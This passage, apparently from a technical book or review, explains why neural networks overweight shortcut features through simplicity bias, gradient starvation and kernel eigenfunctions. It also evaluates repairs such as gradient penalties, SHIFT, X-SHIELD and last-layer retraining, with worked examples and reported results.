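shortcut bias = reliance of the trained model − reliance of the best classifier.

If the best classifier scores −0.2 and the network scores 0.3, the shortcut bias is the difference, 0.5. This measures overweighting by the predictive standard, but only for data whose best classifier is known.

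When the two features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the one with the larger amplitude. If the difference in amplitude was large enough, they preferred that feature even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a larger bias, and networks with a non-linear step (ReLU or tanh) were more biased than a linear network of the same size. Models with one hidden layer and no non-linear step were relatively unbiased.

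In the two-mark example, a linear model did strongly favour the larger mark, but those marks always occurred together, so many different pairs of weights fitted the data equally well. In the experiments, the features often predicted different labels, and a linear model could learn from those cases how much weight to give each feature.

Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of

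amplitude × μ,

where μ measures how far apart the feature places the two classes, in units of its own spread. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28. A feature with three times the amplitude needs a μ of only 0.43 to match it, which corresponds to being right about 67% of the time. The proof replaces the network's exact formula with an approximation and assumes little variation within each class. It also establishes the direction of the preference without showing that the preference is large.

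The size of a feature in an image can act like amplitude. The researchers trained a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. The network favoured the larger shape, even when the smaller one was more predictive. On photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, it relied on the background more than the best classifier would. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network more accurate on birds in the wrong surroundings. This result is better evidence than the excess reliance alone, because the researchers changed a possible cause and measured the effect.

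### Simplicity bias

The idea of availability grew partly out of earlier work on simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to use simple patterns. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature. One piece is enough if low values of the feature mean one class and high values the other, but the boundary needs more if the classes alternate in several bands along the feature's range.

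Researchers measured how much networks relied on each feature by shuffling its values across examples, as permutation importance does. When one simple feature and 249 complex ones each predicted the class perfectly, the networks relied only on the simple one. The researchers then trained four standard image classifiers on joined pictures, with a handwritten 0 above a car in one class and a handwritten 1 above a truck in the other. The classifiers used only the digits, and shuffling the vehicles had no effect on their answers. Yet one of the four designs reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

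In another test, the simple feature alone could give at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature alone could give 100%. The networks still reached only about 95% on new data, and shuffling the simple feature reduced their accuracy to chance. When the researchers removed the simple feature and trained again, the networks reached 100%. By the predictive standard, the simple feature was overweighted. The original networks had classified 98% to 99.9% of their training examples correctly, which suggests that they memorised many of the exceptions to the simple feature instead of learning a complex one.

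### Gradient starvation

If a network can learn a complex feature by itself, something must stop it from learning that feature when a simpler one is present. Gradient starvation is one explanation. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes frequent features depriving rarer ones of gradient. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed it into a broader theory for networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. With two classes, the loss on one example is

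log(1 + e^(−m)),

where m is the score for the right label minus the score for the wrong one. The size of its gradient with respect to m is 1/(1 + eᵐ), and this factor multiplies the update for every feature in the example. It is 0.5 when m is 0 but only 0.018 when m is 4. Once a quickly learned feature has raised m to 4, the other features therefore receive about a twenty-eighth of the original push.

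Pezeshki and colleagues say that one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens for two interacting features in a very wide network. Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" in this theory combines predictivity and availability, so the theory can't show which of them caused the imbalance.

If starvation is the cause, keeping m small should help the slower feature. The researchers tested this with a penalty on large outputs, which they call spectral decoupling. They used pictures of coloured digits, in which the colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training examples but only 10% of the test examples. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty. The network trained with the penalty still learned the colour, but it also used the digit's shape.

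The improvement supports the mechanism, with two reservations. First, the researchers acknowledge that they used the test pictures to choose the strength of the penalty. Second, a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them, and colour was the better predictor during training. Reliance on colour was therefore excessive by the shift standard but not necessarily by the predictive standard.

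Starvation can be temporary. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that networks trained on similar coloured digits learned colour quickly, but shape became dominant later. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that the reverse happens in a task where the correct label depends on a combination of two inputs, like the disease that required exactly one of two genes. In that task, a simpler spurious feature eventually suppresses the correct one.

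The amount of training data may also affect which features a network favours. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) compares learning to sending the labels in as few bits as possible, counting the bits needed to describe the rule and correct its errors. Suppose a simple rule takes 20 bits to describe and is wrong 5% of the time, while a perfect rule takes 300 bits. Correcting the simple rule's errors takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the perfect rule needs fewer bits in total after roughly 980 examples. In the paper's experiments on a partly artificial benchmark, networks switched features in the order this theory predicts.

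### Shortcuts in the neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel gives a more general account of why networks learn some patterns faster. It measures how strongly a training step on one example changes the network's output for another. It is the dot product of two gradients, one for each example, of the output with respect to the network's parameters. In a linear model, these gradients are the inputs. For two pictures that both carry the marks with amplitudes 1 and 3, the kernel is 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10, and the large mark contributes 9 of the 10.

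Over a whole dataset, the kernel has eigenfunctions, which are patterns of output that training learns independently of one another. Each has an eigenvalue λ that sets its speed. With squared loss, the remaining error in a pattern after time t is

initial error × e^(−ηλt),

where η is the learning rate. When the small mark is always right and the large one is right 90% of the time, the eigenvalues are about 9.7 and 0.34. The first pattern depends mostly on the large mark, and training learns it about 29 times as fast as the second. This calculation carries over to extremely wide networks, whose kernel hardly changes during training. In ordinary networks, the kernel changes as they learn.

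Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, applied this account to data in which most examples share a shortcut. They modelled the data as clusters, some large and some small, and proved for linear networks that directions towards large clusters have larger eigenvalues. A network therefore learns the shortcut first. They also calculated how much weight each direction has when training ends. If the clusters' centres are at right angles, the size of the weight is

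πm / (σ² + πm²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is its centre's distance from zero, and σ² is the average variance within clusters. With m = 1 and σ² = 0.1, a cluster with 90% of the data has a weight of 0.9, and one with 10% has a weight of 0.5. If σ² is only 0.001, the weights are 0.999 and 0.99, so the imbalance almost disappears. Lim and colleagues therefore criticise Hermann and colleagues for assuming little variation within each class.

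The formula describes the linear model with the lowest average squared error on the training distribution. It explains why a shortcut keeps its influence after training and why that influence does harm when the clusters' shares change, but it doesn't show that the network gives the shortcut more weight than that linear model would.

The formula also shows a limit on what spectral decoupling can achieve. Lim and colleagues proved that when the penalty is very strong, a linear network's decision boundary approaches the one squared loss would produce, which still favours the larger clusters. Cross-entropy's tendency to produce large margins therefore can't be the only cause of shortcuts.

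The researchers tested the account on a real network, a ResNet-18, using photographs of birds and celebrities. Shortcut labels matched the kernel's leading eigenfunctions better than the true labels did. But the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so this shows that the kernel agrees with behaviour they had already seen, not that it could have identified an unknown shortcut in advance.

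### Low-frequency shortcuts

The joined digits and vehicles were artificial, but *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar preference in practical tasks, using images whose labels depend on fine texture, including tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. Any image is a sum of components that vary slowly across it, such as shading, and components that vary quickly, such as the weave of a cloth. The slow components, called low frequencies, contain most of an image's energy, so they resemble the mark with the larger amplitude.

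The researchers removed frequencies from the test images one group at a time and found that the networks depended mainly on a few of the lowest. They then trained and tested new networks on images with low frequencies removed. Accuracy rose by up to 10% on ordinary images and by up to 40% on images with artificial fog. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of everyday objects, the gain was only 0.6%.

The gain on ordinary images matters most here because removing the low frequencies should not have raised accuracy on data of the same kind if they had been worth their influence. The result doesn't establish why training favoured them. Their larger amplitude and their simplicity are both plausible causes, and removing the low frequencies changes both at once. Şirin and colleagues found that large pretrained models can have the same problem, although some reduced it.

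### Gradient descent or the network's design

Researchers disagree about whether the preference for simple functions comes from gradient descent or from the network's architecture, which is the arrangement of its layers and non-linear steps. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) studied untrained networks with random weights. Almost all the ReLU networks computed simple, slowly varying functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. Networks with tanh or sine steps became much more complex as they grew deeper or their weights grew larger. The preference for simple functions can therefore exist before training, but it depends on the architecture.

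In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) found that training itself is one source of simplicity bias. They proved that when a two-layer network starts from very small weights, the neurons that grow fastest gather around a few directions set by the data, however many neurons there are. For one family of datasets, the bias became stronger late in training, so random weights alone can't explain the simplicity at that stage.

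Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, tested whether the bias comes from gradient descent or from the architecture. They drew random weights until a network classified every training example correctly, then compared such networks with trained ones. Chiang and colleagues had done this in 2023 and concluded that gradient descent was of secondary importance. Peleg and Hein attributed much of that result to unsuitable starting weights in the trained networks. On a task with 16 training images of handwritten digits, random networks averaged 82.8% accuracy on new images, and networks trained from the unsuitable weights averaged 83.6%. Networks trained from standard starting weights reached 96.3%.

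Peleg and Hein found that adding neurons to each layer helped only the trained networks, so they attribute that benefit to gradient descent. Adding layers harmed trained and randomly drawn networks about equally, so they attribute the harm to the architecture. Their method works only for tiny problems, because the number of random draws needed grows exponentially. They also measured overall accuracy rather than reliance on a shortcut.

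The two-mark example shows why the causes are hard to separate. Among pairs of weights drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero, those that give an output of 1 vary widely, but their average is (0.1, 0.3), exactly the pair that gradient descent finds. The larger mark has an advantage under both random sampling and gradient descent because both work with the same weights and amplitudes. In the kernel account, too, the architecture and the data determine the eigenfunctions, and gradient descent learns the leading ones first. The evidence supports a joint cause better than either explanation alone.

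### Explaining one feature in a large network

These results explain why networks often give a feature more influence than its predictivity justifies, but they rarely explain a particular feature in a large network. One obstacle is deciding what counts as a feature. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that no general and rigorous definition exists, which is why earlier studies used partly artificial data. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) also notes that earlier measures of the bias needed carefully controlled datasets. An eigenfunction of the kernel is precisely defined, but it may not match anything a person would recognise, such as a watermark or a background.

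The accounts can also make opposite predictions about the same feature. The photographer's tag on the horse pictures was a simple pattern, so simplicity bias suggests a network should rely on it. But the tag was small and uncommon, so the accounts based on size and cluster share suggest it should have little influence. The neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues tested barely used it. The tag's size could explain that result, but its simplicity could have explained heavy use, so neither explanation would have predicted the result beforehand.

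Language models differ even more from the settings the proofs assume. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) cites findings that transformers, the design behind most language models, typically learn patterns involving few inputs before more complex ones. It also describes simplicity bias as "still not fully explained".

An engineer can test why a network relies on a feature by changing the feature's size, contrast or frequency in the training data and training several new networks. If the new networks rely less on the feature when it is fainter but equally predictive, its contrast was part of the cause. The largest models usually cost too much to retrain, so engineers test smaller versions, which may not favour the same features.

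## Using flagged features to improve accuracy

An engineer who doesn't know why training favoured a feature can still reduce its influence. Whether that makes the network more accurate depends on the test pictures. Suppose a cow classifier can use two clues, grass and the animal's shape. In the training pictures, grass indicates the right label 95% of the time and shape 85%, because some animals are half hidden. When the clues disagree, grass is right more often, so the best classifier for this data follows grass and is right 95% of the time. If the engineer stops the classifier from using grass, accuracy on similar pictures falls to 85%. On pictures where grass is right only half the time, the same change raises accuracy from 50% to 85%.

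Removing a shortcut therefore often lowers accuracy on data like the training set and raises it under distribution shift. It can raise accuracy in both cases if the network relied on the feature more than even the training data justified, as Şirin and colleagues found when they removed low frequencies from images of textures. In the cow example, removing the shortcut raises accuracy whenever grass predicts the label correctly less than 85% of the time in use.

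Engineers usually choose between versions of a model by testing them on a validation set, a group of examples kept out of training. If those examples came from the same source as the training pictures, the version that still uses the grass would score higher. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) warn in *Right for the Right Reasons* that validation accuracy can mislead in this situation.

### Dropping or masking a feature

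The most direct repair is to remove the feature. The engineer can drop it from the data and train a new network, or mask it by replacing its value with a fixed one in the trained network. Masking alone may not be enough. With grass masked, the cow score from earlier becomes 1 × shape, which is never more than 1, so a network that applies the label "cow" only to scores above 2 would never apply it. With a new threshold of 0.5, the network classifies both the cow on the beach and the empty meadow correctly. In a deep network, the engineer can make this kind of adjustment by retraining some of the layers.

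Ross and colleagues built a small dataset that shows how much masking can reduce accuracy without any adjustment. They joined measurements of iris flowers to measurements of tumours, so that the species of the flower indicated the class of the tumour. Networks trained on the joined records classified 92% of similar records correctly. When the researchers removed the four flower measurements from the test records, accuracy fell to 81%.

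Attribution scores alone are also a poor guide to which features to drop, as the examples of the suppressor and the two redundant marks showed. Somebody has to judge which features are irrelevant, and that judgement may be imprecise, so Ross and colleagues prefer to keep a suspect feature but discourage the network from using it.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

They add a penalty to the training loss:

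loss = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ × ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, where yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the network's predicted probability for that class. The middle term is new and penalizes the squared gradients wherever Aₙᵢ is 1. A person sets Aₙᵢ to 1 if feature i should be irrelevant to example n, and to 0 otherwise. Training can then lower the loss by making the network less sensitive to the marked features. The last term discourages large parameters θⱼ.

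A version of the cow score shows how the penalty competes with the data. Dataset A contained a picture of a cow's shape with a target of 1 and an empty meadow with a target of 3. With squared error and a penalty on the grass weight, the loss is

(w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 3)² + λw₂².

The best grass weight is 3/(1 + λ), which is 3 without a penalty, 1.5 when λ is 1 and 0.3 when λ is 9. The penalty shrinks the weight but never makes it zero, and it worsens the fit to the training data. At λ = 9 the empty meadow scores 0.3, far from its target.

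Ross and colleagues tested their loss on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images the shade of the square depended on the digit, and in the test images it was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. The same design reached 96% on test images when trained and tested without squares. After the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, the penalised network also reached 96% on the test images with random shades.

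Because validation accuracy can't be trusted here, they recommend increasing λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about the same size. A much larger λ₁ makes the labels almost irrelevant, so the network does no better than guessing.

Marking features takes work. In another experiment, tiny images could be classified by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. Networks learned the corner rule every time. Marking the corners as irrelevant made them learn the top-row rule instead, but this took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the dataset. When every training step included some marked images, 50 were enough.

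The researchers also tried a procedure that needs no marks. They trained a network, then trained a second one with a penalty on the places where the first network's gradients were largest, and repeated the process. Each new network had to find a different basis for its predictions. On the digits with grey squares, the second network reached the accuracy of a network trained without squares, though some later ones went back to using the squares. A person still has to choose among the networks, and can't do so from ordinary test accuracy.

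A small gradient also doesn't guarantee that the network has stopped relying on a feature. As with the two redundant marks, a penalised network could in principle become insensitive to small changes in the square while still responding to large ones. A cleaner heatmap after this training is weak evidence that the network has stopped relying on the square, because the training optimised the heatmap directly. The test with random shades is much better evidence.

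### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, applied a similar penalty to a shortcut in real medical data. They used 21,654 pictures of skin lesions, 2,282 of them malignant. About half of the benign pictures showed a colourful patch, such as a plaster, but none of the malignant ones did. A network trained without the penalty learned to treat the patch as a sign that the lesion was benign.

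Their method, CDEP, uses contextual decomposition, which splits a network's output into a part β that comes from a chosen group of features and a remainder. Software located the patches by their unusual colours, and the penalty was

λ × Σ |β(patch) − 0|,

where 0 is the importance that the researchers wanted the patch to have. Penalising gradients requires gradients of gradients, which take a lot of memory. Contextual decomposition avoids this because it computes its scores on the way forward through the network.

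The table gives averages over three runs. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of malignant lesions found with the share of "malignant" labels that were correct.

| Training | AUC, pictures without patches | F1, pictures without patches | AUC, all test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, after discarding training pictures with patches | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
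| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

CDEP did best on every measure, including accuracy on pictures like those in the training set. But discarding the patched training pictures, which requires no attribution, gave half of CDEP's improvement in AUC on pictures without patches. Both methods require knowing which pictures have patches. CDEP's further gain of 0.01 is larger than the variation between runs, but it is small.

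The poor result for the gradient penalty may not be typical. Memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to train the network with this penalty using small batches and a low learning rate, and they couldn't try many other settings.

The test pictures also leave out the most dangerous case, a malignant lesion with a patch, which the network might call benign. No malignant picture in the collection had a patch, so neither test set could measure how often the network makes this mistake. Pasting patches onto malignant pictures would have tested this directly.

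### Removing gender from a profession classifier

A person can outline a patch in a photograph, but a biography can reveal someone's gender through names, pronouns and many other words. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, deal with this by removing features inside the network. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each sparse-autoencoder feature affects the classifier's performance on its training data, and keep the features with large effects. The estimate averages gradients at ten points between the feature's activation and zero, much as Integrated Gradients does.
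2. Have a person read examples of text that activate each remaining feature and judge whether the feature is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. If necessary, train the edited classifier further on the same data.

The researchers tested SHIFT on a classifier that used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. Gender predicted the label perfectly, so accuracy on such data could not show whether the classifier had learned profession or gender. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

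The first step found 67 features. The researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including features that promote language associated with women. They compared the results with several alternatives:

| Method | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
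| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Removing 55 neurons chosen with test-set labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Removing 55 sparse features chosen with test-set labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Concept bottleneck probing gives the classifier only a list of numbers that measure how closely a text matches chosen concepts. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50% in the gender column. SHIFT came close to that and raised accuracy on profession by 26.6 percentage points. Further training on the same biographies of male professors and female nurses added 4.6 points. Yet the reliance on gender didn't return, presumably because the removed features stayed at zero.

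The two rows that used test-set labels help show where the gain came from. The labels gave them an unfair advantage by identifying the neurons or features most responsible for predicting gender. Even so, removing neurons worked much worse than SHIFT. Marks and colleagues also tried applying SHIFT to neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. With sparse features, choosing by human judgement worked as well on average as choosing by the labels, and better in the worst group.

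Attribution only reduced a very large dictionary to 67 features, few enough for people to read in reasonable time. People then judged which of these were irrelevant. The comparison doesn't include removing 55 of the 67 features at random, which would have measured how much that judgement added. The experiment also used a very small model and a shortcut that anyone would recognise. A reader of tissue slides may find it far harder to say which features are irrelevant.

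### A benchmark based on SHIFT

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turned SHIFT into an automatic test, and *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes it under the name Spurious Correlation Removal. The score is

S = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (accuracy with clean training − original accuracy).

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains that a score of 1 means removing the features recovered all the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation, and a score of 0 means it recovered none. With the figures from Marks and colleagues, the formula gives 26.6/31.1, or about 0.86, for SHIFT without further training and about 0.44 for removing neurons.

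SHIFT relies on a human to judge which features to remove. The benchmark instead trains a second classifier to predict the spurious attribute, such as gender, and removes the features with the highest attribution scores for that classifier. This requires labels for the shortcut, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well SHIFT can remove a shortcut that nobody had labelled or even suspected, which was its main attraction.

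The benchmark also ranks autoencoders rather than methods of repair, and the ranking can depend on the language model and the number of features active at once. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) compared their way of training autoencoders with the standard one. Theirs scored higher at every setting on Pythia-160M. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, the standard method scored slightly higher when about 110 or fewer features were active at once, and theirs scored higher above that. The benchmark uses only two datasets, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), so small differences in score are weak evidence that one autoencoder is better than another.

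### Scores without a human judge

Some methods feed attribution scores straight back into training, without asking anyone which features are irrelevant. Sevillano, Luengo and Herrera (2024), in *X-SHIELD*, divide each training image into 64 squares and use gradients to find the least important ones. They fill a chosen percentage of these with the image's average colour and add a penalty if the network's prediction changes. If p is the prediction for the original image and q the prediction for the altered one, the penalty is

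KL(q, p) + KL(p, q),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If hiding the squares changes the probabilities of two classes from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3, the penalty is about 0.27. If nothing changes, it is 0.

The researchers trained two network designs on seven image datasets. X-SHIELD had higher test accuracy than ordinary training in 13 of the 14 comparisons, with differences ranging from −0.05 to +1.77 percentage points. For most datasets, the researchers tried several settings for the share of squares to hide and reported the best result. This favours X-SHIELD, because ordinary training had only one setting.

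They also ran a control, called R-SHIELD, which hides random squares. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from X-SHIELD's. Averaging the reported figures for the six smaller datasets gives a gain over ordinary training of 0.92 points for X-SHIELD and 0.81 points for R-SHIELD. Random hiding, which uses no attribution, therefore produced nearly nine tenths of X-SHIELD's average gain. EIN Presswire's *From opaque to accountable* (2026), a press release about the work, repeats the 13 wins out of 14 but leaves out this control.

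Sevillano and colleagues still recommend X-SHIELD because it did better on most of their measures of explanation quality, which are separate from accuracy. One such measure is whether repeated explanations of the same image agree.

X-SHIELD also isn't designed to remove shortcuts. It hides the squares that the network uses least, so a watermark that the network relies on heavily would usually stay visible. The penalty would then push the network to give the same answer when other parts of the picture are hidden, which could strengthen its reliance on the watermark. The reported test images came from the same collections as the training images, so they couldn't reveal this effect.

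Researchers can also use scores to select training examples. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this for reward models, which rate a language model's answers during its training. They identified the sparse features whose activity differed most between preferred and rejected answers, and had GPT-4o pick out 32 that concerned safety. They then discarded the answer pairs that scored lowest on these features and retrained the reward model. They report better results on safety tests, where the original models already scored 92% and 95%. This repair changes the data, so a later model trained on the filtered data would benefit too.

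### Random explanations that work just as well

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) is the most thorough test of whether the accuracy gains credited to explanations actually come from them. Visual question answering (VQA) requires a model to answer a written question about a picture. Models often answer from the question alone. For example, a model asked the colour of a banana can say "yellow" without using the picture, because most pictures of bananas show yellow ones. The VQA-CPv2 dataset penalises this by giving the test questions a different mix of answers from the training questions.

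Two methods, HINT and Self-Critical Reasoning, had improved accuracy on this test by 8 to 10 percentage points. Both train the model to have larger gradients in the parts of the picture that people consider relevant. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the relevant and irrelevant parts swapped, and again with random parts. They averaged the results over five runs.

| Regions that training emphasised | Test accuracy with HINT | Test accuracy with Self-Critical Reasoning |
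|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant regions | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random regions, fixed in advance | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random regions, changed on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The choice of region made no significant difference. For each method, versions using different regions also got mostly the same questions right and wrong.

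The researchers argue that both methods work by disrupting training, so that the model partly unlearns which answers are common. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%, which supports this. On a related dataset whose test questions had the usual mix of answers, accuracy fell from 64.4% to between 59.1% and 61.5%. To test their explanation, the researchers tried a penalty that ignores the pictures and pushes the scores of all answers towards zero. With this penalty applied to only 1% of the training examples, accuracy on VQA-CPv2 was 48.9%.

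Accuracy under distribution shift improved, but not because of the human explanations. The explanations did have some effect, since models trained with relevant regions based correct answers on those regions more often. Even with HINT, though, this was true of only 29.8% of correct answers.

The result may not hold for every penalty. Almost anything that weakens a model's memory of common answers improves accuracy on VQA-CPv2, whereas the grey squares on the digits were a specific and local shortcut. Ross and colleagues found that the choice of pixels mattered a lot in the tiny images with two rules. Penalising every pixel except the corners let a network reach 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 for ordinary training. Penalising the corners made learning slower at first. Even so, a study that reports a gain from penalising flagged features should include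 a run that penalises random features, and the skin-lesion comparison doesn't include one.

### Retraining only the last layer

Another control is to correct the network without using any explanation. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) first tested whether a network that relies on a background has also learned to recognise the object. They trained a network on pictures of waterbirds and landbirds in which the background matched the bird 95% of the time. It was right 73.8% of the time on the worst combination of bird and background. With the test birds on plain grey, it reached 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds.

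So the network had learned the birds almost as well as it could, and the harm came largely from how its last layer combined the features. Their fix, deep feature reweighting, freezes the earlier layers and retrains only the last one on a small set of pictures in which the background doesn't predict the bird. They report that this matches or beats much more complicated methods on standard tests.

The cow score shows why attribution isn't necessary. Suppose an engineer has four pictures, one for each combination of cow or no cow and grass or no grass, and sets a target of 1 for the pictures with cows and 0 for the others. Fitting the two weights to these pictures gives exactly 1 for cow and 0 for grass. The engineer doesn't need to know that grass had a weight of 3, or even that grass was the problem.

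*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) points out that last-layer retraining requires a subset of data that the shortcut doesn't affect, with all the groups equally represented. Somebody usually has to know what the shortcut is to collect this subset. Heatmaps may help by suggesting which groups to balance.

Training the profession classifier on balanced data, which is much the same as retraining a last layer, gave 93.0% accuracy on profession, and SHIFT with further training gave 93.1%. So an engineer who already has balanced, labelled biographies gains little from running the attribution and reading 67 features. SHIFT is valuable when such data doesn't exist, for instance because the records include no male nurses.

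*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that researchers rarely test these methods against similar ones, and often develop them separately, under different names and with different assumptions about the available data.

### When another shortcut takes over

Successfully repairing one shortcut can make another worse. Suppose every picture of a horse in the training data contains the horse's outline and a faint mark, each with an amplitude of 1, and a bright mark with an amplitude of 3. A linear model starts with all its weights at zero and learns to output 1. As in the earlier example with two marks, each feature contributes in proportion to its squared amplitude. The outline and the faint mark each contribute 1/11 of the output, and the bright mark contributes 9/11.

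An engineer notices the bright mark in a heatmap, erases it from every picture and retrains the network. The outline and the faint mark now contribute ½ each. The repair helped with a horse without marks, for which the output rises from 0.09 to 0.5, but the output for a car with the faint mark rises by the same amount. The network now relies on the faint mark more than five times as heavily as before, and a test that only checks the bright mark would not detect this.

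Li and colleagues found in 2023 that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another, and named the effect after the arcade game Whac-a-Mole, according to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026). *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey about language models, cites the same finding and lists how several shortcuts interact as a problem for future research. *Peel, Don't Whack* adds that there has been no theory of when the effect occurs.

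This may not always happen. *MiMu* (2025) presents a method for reducing several shortcuts at once, and suggests that combining a strong shortcut with a weak one can make a model rely less on the strong one. It leaves open how shortcuts interact.

A growing number of researchers try to counter more shortcuts by editing the training pictures, for example by replacing backgrounds or erasing watermarks while keeping the labels. Generative models now make many of these edits. But the edits address only the shortcuts that somebody thought of. *Peel, Don't Whack* cites a proof that no method can identify shortcuts in general from the training data alone, because two causal explanations can fit the same data but imply that different features will stay reliable.

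If grass and cows always appear together in the training pictures, for example, the data can't show whether the task is to recognise cows or pastures. That information has to come from a person's judgement, from balanced data, or from edits that change one feature without changing the label. An attribution score computed from the same network and pictures doesn't supply it.

### Repairing a weight without knowing its origin

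The two cow datasets from earlier produce the same weights for different reasons, but setting the grass weight to 0 gives (1, 0) in both cases. An engineer who wants to fix only this network, and knows what the weight should be, can ignore how the network was trained. Similarly, the researchers in the biography and bird experiments, and those who silenced Bible-verse neurons in the comparison of 9.11 and 9.8, did not first establish how training had produced the unwanted influence.

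These repairs worked because the network had already learned better features. Kirichenko and colleagues also found a case where it hadn't. They trained networks on joined pictures of digits and vehicles, much like the ones Shah and colleagues used. When the digit matched the label in 99% of the training pictures, a simple classifier could still identify the vehicle from the network's internal features almost as accurately as a network trained on vehicles alone, but it could not when the digit matched in every picture. Removing the digit features from a network trained on pictures where the digit always matched would leave too little to replace them, so the engineer would have to find new pictures and retrain the earlier layers.

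The origin of the weight also matters if training continues. Suppose an engineer sets the grass weight to 0 and then trains the model further on dataset A. The empty meadow still has its target of 3, so gradient descent restores the old weight unless a mask or penalty stays in place. Correcting the target removes the cause for this model and every later one trained on the data. In dataset B, the same search would find no single bad picture, so the engineer would have to collect pictures of grass and cows that show one without the other.

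Removing a feature also fails when its correct influence isn't zero, as with the asthma term in the pneumonia model. Choosing a better value for that term requires knowing how hospitals had treated patients with asthma.

Engineers often take a large model that somebody else has trained on a huge general collection of data and train it briefly on their own. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* says it remains unclear how to reduce shortcuts effectively in this setting. If a shortcut came from the original training, which the engineers may be unable to change, cleaning their own data may not remove it. They may then have to rely on a mask or a new last layer, and test the model again whenever its supplier releases a new version.
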